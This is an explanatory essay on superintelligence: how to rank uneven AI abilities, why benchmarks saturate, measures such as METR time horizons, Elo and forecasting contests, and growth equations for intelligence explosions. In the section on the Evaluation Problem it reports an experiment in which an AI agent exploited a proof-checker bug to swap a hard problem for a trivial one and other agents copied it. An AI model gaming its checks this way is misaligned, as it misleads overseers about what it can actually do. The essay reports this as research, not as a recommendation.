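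Schneider uses "strict AGI" for a machine whose behaviour on cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. Repairing every deficit in a chatbot would not make it a strict AGI, because developers would also have to dumb down its strengths, and she sees no reason why they would. So superintelligence could arrive without strict AGI ever existing, and anyone waiting for a humanlike machine as a warning might miss its arrival. In an interview with Eric Markowitz, she said she expects superintelligence to emerge from savant-like systems that link together.

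A believer in the linear model can accept most of this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider comparing progress to climbing a mountain. Climbers take different paths, but all who reach the summit pass the three-quarters mark. Similarly, a machine could pass overall human level with a mixture of abilities very unlike a human's. They reject the comparison because they think the mountain has no well-defined summit or three-quarters mark.

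Their own term is "strange intelligence". An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours in what it does or how it does it. AI is the strangest intelligence people have encountered, since evolution didn't shape it and it has no body to feed. They therefore predict that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious. For example, researchers can make an image classifier mislabel a picture by altering it in ways that no person would notice. An experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, which counts against critics who took the errors as proof that classifiers understand nothing. Humans have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from those that humans lack general intelligence.

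The label "alien intelligence" may explain too little. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) argues that such talk avoids most of the philosophical questions and judges systems only by their behaviour, although two systems can behave alike while working very differently. The distinction between inward and outward familiarity partly answers this objection. The label may also be hard to refute, because it leads us to expect both brilliant successes and absurd failures. It becomes testable only if it predicts where the failures will occur. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give some indication of this, noting that machines struggle to interpret everyday visual scenes, whereas people struggle with abstract logic.

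### The odd failures in Humanity's First Exam

Nine months later, Google researchers published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test that bears on this prediction. It consists of elementary tasks that people find easy but that at least one leading model had got wrong. One is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

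The researchers wrote several variants of each question, with the same logic but different details. Four people tried each original question without a calculator or other aid, and the researchers dropped it if fewer than three got it right. After an audit for ambiguous wording and wrong answers, 136 families of four questions remained. Of these 544 questions, 316 include an image.

Kelly and colleagues asked each of 18 models every question six times. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. A stricter measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or sixteen out of sixteen. On that measure the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 92% for GPT-6.2 Astra to about 81% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and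 miscounted objects.

The test was made from questions that had already fooled a model, so these rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, and the design didn't force the failures into the pattern that emerged. People were least accurate on mathematics and rule-following (76%) and most accurate on vision (84%). The models showed the reverse order, from 98% on mathematics and rule-following to 83% on vision. The human and model figures come from different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Across 19 finer categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. This is close to what Chilson and Schwitzgebel had expected.

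Many of the failures look like blind spots rather than carelessness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on a single try and 97.9% when one success in four tries was enough, so it tended to miss the same questions every time. Extra reasoning also helped little with vision. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort raised its score on the strict measure by 42 points in mathematics and rule-following, but by only 3 in vision. Models from different companies shared some blind spots. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but made few errors on the other three. However, averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model sometimes got right.

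The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than the models. Individual people got 91% of the original questions in the final set right, even though the researchers had already removed those that people found hardest. Nobody asked them to repeat their answers. Someone with an independent 9% chance of error each time would get sixteen answers in a row right only about a fifth of the time. People also made odd mistakes. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four named a real treaty.

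The blind spots may also be shrinking. On the strict measure, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31% in vision and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 62%. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines have a different architecture. The exam results are consistent with that view, but equally consistent with the gap closing within a few generations of models.

### Could one machine be better at everything?

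Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, predicted in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that no machine will ever beat people at every task. He complained that people picture intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, that one can keep turning up. If it were, scientists could rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, but he knew of no evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

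Kevin Kelly also argued from engineering that designers can't optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. He noted that two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

Trade-offs of this kind keep a general machine from matching the best possible specialist, but they don't keep it from outperforming people, unless people are already close to the best possible. A modern phone is a worse computer than a machine built only for computing, but it easily outperforms the specialised computers of the 1970s.

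Another way around the trade-off is to put many algorithms in one AI agent and have it choose between them. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, points out that software can do this, whereas people can't easily transfer their skills to one another. A machine that combined every human skill, each at the level of a competent specialist, would have a far wider range than any individual. It would have a good claim to be superintelligent by standards that compare a machine with individual people, although the best specialist in each field would still outperform it.

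Yampolskiy goes further and denies that people are general intelligences. AI systems can estimate a person's age and sex from an image of the retina, and he doubts that people could learn such skills. He defines an AGI as a system that can learn anything that any agent can learn. Such a system would already be a superintelligence, so on his account there is no delay between the two. This follows from his definition and doesn't apply to AGI in the usual sense. He also judges that an agent combining the abilities of the machines of 2020 would outperform any person on average across all possible problems. That average depends on how the problems are weighted, so the objection about Model X and Model Y applies here too.

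The computer scientist Stuart Russell answers Kevin Kelly in his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. A machine could exceed people in every relevant dimension, which would make it smarter even by Kelly's strict standard. But Russell doesn't think the argument needs this assumption. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because humans allow it. The example shows that a few abilities can give one species power over another, whether or not minds can be ranked on a single line.

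### Ranking without weights

Russell's first reply does not require a single scale. Poggio Lab, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a "more intelligent" model as one that has all of another's capabilities "and then some". A similar rule for scores is that one system outranks another if it does better on every task. Here are three imaginary systems with scores out of 100:

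| Task | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 90 | 60 | 95 |
| Counting objects in photographs | 50 | 80 | 85 |
| Translating | 70 | 67 | 75 |
| **Average with equal weights** | 70 | 69 | 85 |
| **Average with half the weight on counting** | 65 | 72 | 85 |

A is ahead of B with equal weights, and B is ahead when counting has half the weight, so their ranking depends on the weights chosen. C leads A by 5, 35 and 5 points on the three tasks. Its lead in any weighted average is a weighted average of those three numbers, so it is at least 5. The same reasoning gives C a lead of at least 5 over B. C also comes out ahead under any other method in which a better score on a task always raises the total, even if a point on one task is worth more than a point on another.

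A machine that did better than every human at every task would therefore outrank them all under Model X, Model Y and any other reasonable model, so superintelligence in this sense needs no scalar measure of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not say that such a machine is impossible, but they think it much less likely than one that is superhuman in some ways and deficient in others. On this point, they disagree with Russell about what engineers will build, not about what "superintelligence" means.

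The rule leaves most pairs unranked. If abilities at ten tasks were unrelated, the chance that either of two equally good systems led on all ten would be 1 in 512. Real abilities correlate, so clear cases are more common. In the strict scores from Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra beats both GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon in all four broad categories. Sol and Neon can't be ranked, because Sol is ahead in vision and reasoning while Neon is ahead in mathematics and spatial tasks. Even Astra's lead is not secure, because the ranges of uncertainty overlap. Each category is also an average over finer ones, so a system can lead in a category while trailing in part of it.

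### How "virtually all" brings the weights back

Superiority at every task is too strict a test for most purposes. Under that test, humans don't outrank chimpanzees, because chimpanzees do better at a memory task, and a machine far superior to humans at everything else would fail over one trivial exception. Bostrom's definition avoids this by requiring superiority in *virtually* all domains of interest, but someone then has to decide which exceptions are minor.

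Counting the tasks at which a machine loses to people doesn't settle whether minds can be ranked on a single line, because the count depends on how finely one divides the tasks. Suppose a machine beats people at nine tasks out of ten and loses only at vision. If someone divides vision into ten tasks, such as counting objects and reading signs, and the machine loses at all of them, its share of wins falls from 90% to 47% (nine out of nineteen), though the machine hasn't changed. Counting each task once means choosing to give every task equal weight, however the tasks are divided.

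Allowing exceptions can also destroy the order altogether. Suppose that three systems, D, E and F, take the first three places at three tasks as follows:

| Task | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | D | E | F |
| Counting objects | F | D | E |
| Translating | E | F | D |

System D can beat E at two tasks out of three, while E beats F and F beats D by the same margin, so ranking them by who wins more tasks produces a loop. Requiring a larger majority doesn't rule out loops, but they then need more systems. For example, ten systems can each beat the next at nine tasks out of ten, while the tenth beats the first at nine out of ten.

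These problems matter least when a machine falls short of people only in a few abilities that hardly anyone cares about. A machine that surpassed people at everything except remembering the smell of a particular room would count as superintelligent under nearly any weighting of abilities that people would seriously propose. The problems matter most for machines like today's, whose weaknesses include seeing, which is central to human life.

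### Why exponential growth needs more than an order

Many accounts of an intelligence explosion put time on one axis and intelligence on the other. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that without a linear order on the second axis, whatever grows exponentially can't be intelligence. An order is necessary, but it isn't enough. Suppose four generations of AI each beat the one before at every task, and three researchers give them scores:

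| Generation | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 75 |
| Third | 4 | 3 | 87.5 |
| Fourth | 8 | 4 | 93.75 |

All three scales put the generations in the same order. On the first, intelligence grows exponentially. On the second it rises steadily, and on the third each gain is half the size of the last and the total never reaches 100. We can't determine which scale is right from superiority at every task. We can say that growth is speeding up only if we can compare the sizes of the gains, and that intelligence has doubled only if the scale also has a true zero. Given its assumptions, the Epoch Capabilities Index lets us compare gains, but it has no true zero.

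Some formal orderings deliberately ignore how much one agent outscores another. *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, a 2019 paper on agents like those of Legg and Hutter, considers only which environments each agent wins. A lead of 10,000 points in an environment helps an agent no more than a lead of 0.00001. The paper's justification is that every environment has an otherwise identical twin with rewards 10,000 times as large, so the size of a lead is uninformative. The method can compare any two agents once someone has chosen a rule for which sets of environments decide the comparison, but it doesn't define "twice as intelligent".

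A ranking allows one kind of acceleration, in which better machines arrive at shorter and shorter intervals. Each generation might beat the previous one at every task and arrive in half the time. But if the improvements shrank as they do on the third scale, the final machine might be barely better than the fourth. Forecasters who predict an explosion therefore need either a scale that measures the size of gains or a different quantity that already has units, such as the number of problems machines solve in a day.

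## How could ability beyond the best humans be measured?

A test can track progress to superintelligence only if it still works after machines overtake people, and most AI tests don't. People write the questions and answers for these tests, and no system can score above 100%. Tests such as games between machines and unsolved mathematical problems avoid these limits, but each covers only part of what people mean by intelligence. Broader tests usually depend on human judges.

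### Why tests stop working near the top

A test *saturates* when systems get nearly every question right, and it can then no longer distinguish between strong systems. Mistakes in the answer key make this worse. If three of 100 answers in the key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score 97, while one that repeats the key's mistakes can score 100.

The usual remedy for a saturated benchmark is to write a harder one. Genewein and colleagues note that benchmarks saturate faster and faster, and that developers already struggle to replace them quickly enough. Nobody can supply an answer key for questions beyond the best experts.

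Experts can grade work that has no answer key, but only while they can tell good work from better work. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that surprised expert commentators and proved highly effective. A panel grading the moves one at a time might well have marked it down. Nobody had to rely on expert opinion, because the rules of Go decide who wins, but no such rules exist for judging a research proposal or a plan for tax reform.

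### The Evaluation Problem

Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the *Evaluation Problem*. Developers need frequent numerical feedback on AI's general intelligence. This feedback must work above human level and be able to expand as fast as AI improves. Nobody knows how to provide it, and the lack of it could also slow AI's self-improvement.

A powerful system can also raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the test, without becoming more able. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread to other agents, but some objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. A count of the problems solved would have reflected cheating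 as well as mathematical skill.

Genewein and colleagues see two ways to measure ability beyond the best humans. Developers could automate test writing, for example by having one AI set problems for another, but nobody has shown how to make a practical set of such tests cover general intelligence. Developers could instead give AI an open-ended goal that requires general intelligence, such as advancing science, though feedback on such goals tends to be slow and noisy.

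People might therefore fail to recognise a superintelligence, and they certainly would if they gave it only mundane tasks that an ordinary model can also do, such as writing a polite email. Genewein and colleagues' own criterion for superintelligence is impractical as a test. People can confirm that a machine is superhuman at chess, but they have no benchmark for superhuman ability in general.

### Games and Elo ratings

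The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, turns the results of games into ratings. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score in a game is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players each expect 0.5. A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent expects 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Players who do better than expected gain points. The curve has the same shape as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an opponent's rating in place of a benchmark's difficulty.

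Ratings can keep rising after machines overtake people, because the opponents improve too. Suppose the human champion is rated 2,850, a program is rated 3,250 and a newer program is rated 3,650. The newer program can earn its rating without playing a person. The formula predicts that the champion would get about one point from a hundred games against it.

Elo ratings compare players only within one game. Ratings of 3,000 in chess and 3,000 in Go don't represent equal skill, because each depends on the other players of that game. Ratings may also level off near perfection. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as most experts believe, a perfect player and a nearly perfect one will draw almost every game and have almost the same rating.

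A player with a high rating can still lose to a weak opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit blind spots in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Amateurs could beat this attacker, yet it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. A single rating per player can't represent a loop in which KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the attacker and the attacker beats KataGo.

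### The length of tasks an AI can finish

METR's time horizon measures AI ability by the time skilled people take to complete tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled people to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. METR then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve that shows how the AI's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the AI a 50% chance of success.

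The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an AI can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. At the horizon length, an AI's chance of success is even on average but varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and completed the rest on some attempts.

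A time horizon has no fixed maximum, but researchers can locate the 50% point only if they have tasks that the AI fails. By early 2026, METR was running out of such tasks. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even an enlarged set of tasks as "nearly saturated", and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

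METR published new results that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

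Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor doesn't raise its difficulty for AI by a fixed amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

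The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more secure than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about human completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger contractors attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

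Even with an unlimited supply of long tasks, human lifespans would limit the measure. A working life is about 80,000 hours, or 2,000 working weeks. A horizon of one week would reach that length after 11 doublings, which would take a little over three years at 3.6 months per doubling. Beyond that point, no individual could work long enough to provide a completion time. A task that no person can do also has no length on this scale, even if a machine can do it in a minute.

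### Paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often judges consider the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent in that paper scored 2.5%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% by November 2026, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

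The index measures useful ability more directly than a chess rating does, but it can't measure ability beyond the professionals. A building design slightly better than the professional's counts the same as one that no architect could have produced. A second professional would probably not score 100% either, so the score that represents parity with people is unknown but probably below the maximum.

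Clients could also compare speed and price, which can keep improving past human level. But a machine that did ordinary professional work a thousand times faster than a person would show only what Vinge called "weak superhumanity".

### Unsolved problems with checkable answers

Unsolved mathematical problems can be used as a test even though nobody knows the answers. Following a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so people can confirm work that they could not have produced.

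In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026 and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The model could not have copied the answer from its training data, because nobody had found it in 80 years.

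On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

Mathematicians regularly solve open problems, so solving one is not superhuman in itself. The unit distance disproof shows that a machine can do research at the frontier of mathematics, but not that it can do it better than people. The October manuscripts are stronger evidence of superhuman ability because there are so many. Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians in history, published about 1,500 papers, and OpenAI released almost half that number in a day. The comparison is rough because papers differ greatly in importance.

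The success rate, about 9%, is harder to interpret. Nobody knows how many of the 4,000 problems anyone could solve, and adding 4,000 much harder ones would roughly halve the rate without changing the model. There is also no comparable rate for humans, because mathematicians choose their problems and may spend years on one.

Checking the proofs also takes work. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The others need human readers, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. A proof checker can't determine whether a theorem was worth proving, so this kind of test is a better measure of the ability to solve problems than of the ability to choose them.

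### Forecasting contests

In a forecasting contest, entrants give probabilities for future events, and the organisers later score them against the outcomes. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines. No AI had won it before. AFP reported the result in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), as did the Hindustan Times in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

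A separate comparison suggests that machines have caught up with the best human forecasters but not passed them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

Luck makes small differences in skill hard to detect. Suppose that many independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, and that one forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The first forecaster will average 0.21 and the second 0.22, but the first will do worse on every event that doesn't happen. It would take about 340 events for the expected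 difference between their average scores to reach twice its standard error.

The randomness of events also limits how accurate forecasts can be. A superintelligence can't do better than 50% on a fair coin, and if events are nearly as random as that, a good forecaster and a perfect one will get similar scores. Forecasting contests are still a broader test than chess or mathematics because they cover a wide range of subjects, but the organisers can't score the forecasts until the events happen.

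### Compression

Someone who recognises 1, 4, 9, 16 as the square numbers can replace the list with a short rule and predict the next number. Compression tests use this link between short descriptions and good predictions. Genewein and colleagues point to SuperARC, a 2026 test by Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, which generates tasks by algorithm at chosen levels of Kolmogorov complexity and measures how well a system can model data compactly and predict how it continues. Since the difficulty doesn't depend on human data, Genewein and colleagues think such tests might keep working far above human level.

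Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints given data, is uncomputable, but test-makers can still compare two systems by having each write a program that prints the same data and checking which program is shorter. A system may also find a shorter program than the one the test-maker used.

A larger problem, as with the Legg-Hutter score, is that complexity differs from difficulty. A standard encryption program with a 128-bit key can turn a string of zeros into output that looks random. The rule behind the output is short, but no known method could recover the key in a practical amount of time. A task that every system fails doesn't help to rank them. A high score would show skill at finding patterns in abstract data, but that skill may not carry over to negotiating or running a laboratory.

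### Rediscovering general relativity

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of scientific originality. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* describes a version in which researchers would train an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said that success would amount to AGI, while Genewein and colleagues present an earlier version of his proposal as a test for superintelligence. Hardly anyone could pass it, so it is far too strict if AGI means matching a typical person. Because Einstein did derive the theory, a machine that passed would match but not surpass the best human at this task.

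Genewein and colleagues value the test because it calls for a new way of thinking. They use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing field of ideas, and creating a new field. They think most of AI's achievements so far, including its new theorems, belong to the first two kinds, and that the third may distinguish a superintelligence.

*The Einstein Test*, an opinion piece, describes how to run such a trial. Developers would first submit their system's design and training procedure. An expert committee would then choose a historical breakthrough that the system had not seen, and supply a dataset of everything known before the breakthrough and nothing discovered afterwards.

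Preparing that dataset would be difficult, because a single modern footnote in a reprint of an old paper could reveal the answer. A failure would also be hard to interpret. People had written far less by 1911 than today's models learn from, so the system might fail from a lack of text rather than a lack of insight. The committee would also be comparing the answer with Einstein's, so it could at first mistake a better theory for a wrong one.

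### Do superhuman results show general ability?

The mathematical and forecasting results came from different systems, so they don't show that any single machine is superhuman at both. Models that lead in one field can repeatedly fail easy questions about pictures. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, where one ability drives all the others, and a "contingent" one. Success at research mathematics would predict success in other fields in the deep world but not in the contingent one.

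AI is also likely to be strongest where its ability is easiest to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. This method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Because the fields with the best tests of superhuman ability tend to be those with the best training, a list of superhuman results will probably overstate general ability.

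METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

Data from inside companies also suggest a gap between AI performance on tests and at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from ECI scores with figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The inferred horizons were extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements, and Naam considers the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, but neither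 point seems likely to explain all of such a large gap.

A machine's superhuman ability could also go unrecognized if nobody can score the task. Suppose a government followed an AI's advice in a trade negotiation. It would see one outcome and would never find out what the best human adviser could have achieved.

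## When would self-improving AI produce a singularity?

A singularity, in the strict sense, is growth without limit in a finite time. Self-improving AI produces one only if the rounds of improvement shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. Large improvements aren't enough if each round still takes a month. The early arguments for an intelligence explosion included little about this timing, but most of the recent mathematics is about it.

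### From better machines to better designers

Good inferred that an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Chalmers explains why this step can repeat. If people built the first such machine, it is one of the machines that people can design. It can design a machine better than any of those, and therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. This implies a sequence of improving machines, but not how large each improvement would be.

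Chalmers's 2010 version has three premises:

1. Within centuries, people will build AI, meaning a machine of at least average human intelligence.
2. Within decades of that, AI+ will follow, a machine more intelligent than any human.
3. Within decades of AI+, superintelligence (AI++) will follow.

If all three premises hold, superintelligence will arrive within centuries. Each premise includes the condition that no *defeater* intervenes. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

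For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too. The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Some methods can't go further. For example, copying a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. But developers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer, and Chalmers expects one of these *extendible* methods to produce the first AI or to follow soon after it.

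The third premise depends on what he calls a *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first machine. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total gain over infinitely many generations is only about 21%.

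Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, though he thinks the thesis has some plausibility. His evidence is that small differences in design ability among people seem to lead to large differences in what they design, as between Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, and an average person. This is weak support, because it shows that a gifted designer can produce something far more important, while the thesis requires each generation of designers to produce better designers. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects Chalmers's defence. He argues that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the case for scepticism.

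Another objection is that intelligence may not be a single quantity. Chalmers replies that the argument does not require it to be one. It requires only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another ability that people care about and that rises with the first, such as scientific reasoning. The link can be loose, as long as a large enough gain in programming always brings some gain in reasoning. An explosion in programming ability would then also improve reasoning, though not necessarily wisdom or the ability to make peace.

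The possible defeaters include wars, shortages of resources, legal bans and lack of interest. Chalmers thinks the most likely ones concern motivation. People may decide to stop, or an AI+ may conclude that creating a successor is against its own interests. He discussed a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, and they agreed that the US government would not impose one, because a foreign power might then build the machine first.

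If the argument succeeds, superintelligence will arrive, but a singularity also depends on the pace of improvement. In the example with gains of 10%, suppose that each generation takes a year to design the next. A hundredfold gain then takes 49 years, and intelligence is finite at every date. Now suppose that each generation also works 10% faster than the one before, so that the second design takes about eleven months and the third about ten. Infinitely many generations then fit into eleven years. Chalmers calls this acceleration a speed explosion and treats it as logically independent of the intelligence explosion.

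### The growth equation

Economists have an equation for how research effort turns into technology, and several groups have recently applied it to AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which A increases. The exponent λ measures the returns to effort. Doubling E multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, which is less than two if the extra researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If effort stays the same, doubling A multiplies the *growth rate*, (dA/dt)/A, by 2^(−β). With β = 1, software that is twice as good improves at half the percentage rate.

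As long as people do the research, E depends on how many of them companies hire. Under full automation it depends on A. If a better program needs half the computing power to run, the same computers can run twice as many copies of it, so the research workforce doubles. Chan and colleagues therefore set E = kA, where k is a constant. When A measures how cheaply developers can train a more capable system, the same step requires an extra assumption, which the paper calls potentially questionable, that a gain in capability is worth a proportional gain in numbers. Substituting kA for E gives

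dA/dt = c × A^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β and c = k^λ

The growth rate is now g = c × A^ε, and the sign of ε determines whether g rises or falls as A grows. When A rises by 1%, g changes by about ε%. Since A grows at the rate g, g grows at the rate εg, so dg/dt = εg².

The result is easier to see in terms of 1/g, which is how long A would take to double if it kept increasing by the same amount each year. This time falls by exactly ε years every year. If the initial growth rate is 1 per year and ε is 0.2, 1/g starts at one year and falls by 0.2 years each year. It reaches zero after five years, when growth becomes infinitely fast. In general, the blow-up comes after 1/(ε × initial growth rate).

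If ε is zero, 1/g never changes and A grows exponentially. If ε is −0.2, 1/g lengthens by 0.2 years every year and growth slows. The table shows A as a multiple of its initial value in each case, again with an initial growth rate of 1 per year.

| Years | ε = 0.2 (hyperbolic) | ε = 0 (exponential) | ε = −0.2 (slower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 13 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 98 | 20 | 10 |
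| 4 | 3,125 | 55 | 19 |
| 4.5 | 100,000 | 90 | 25 |
| 5 | infinite | 148 | 32 |

After one year the three cases are hard to tell apart, and in the hyperbolic case all the growth beyond 100,000-fold happens in the last six months. Growth never stops in the slowest case either, because an equation built from powers puts no upper limit on A. In the long run, A grows in that case as the fifth power of time.

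Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that when A measures computational efficiency, the equation describes an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion, in which A could rise a millionfold without any system becoming more intelligent than the first. Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, but nobody has yet modelled that part properly.

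### Why infinity marks the end of the model

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. Li, Gao and colleagues note in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) that the curve went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, and that world population was still finite a month before that date.

The curve failed long before 2026. A hyperbola of this kind doubles each time the remaining time halves, so it implied that population would double between 1960 and 1993 and again by 2010. Population nearly doubled in the first period but grew by only about a quarter in the second. The hyperbola forecast population well for some decades, but its infinity was a sign that something the equation left out, in this case falling birth rates, would have to slow growth before 2026.

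The first hyperbolic model of self-improving AI came from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Computer speeds had been doubling at regular intervals. In Ord's account of the model, AI systems take over designing faster computers when a doubling takes two years. Their first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year because they now run twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. In the model, speed becomes infinite after four years. But Ord notes that each doubling of chip speed has needed more researchers and more money than the last, that factories take time to build, and that physics limits chip speed.

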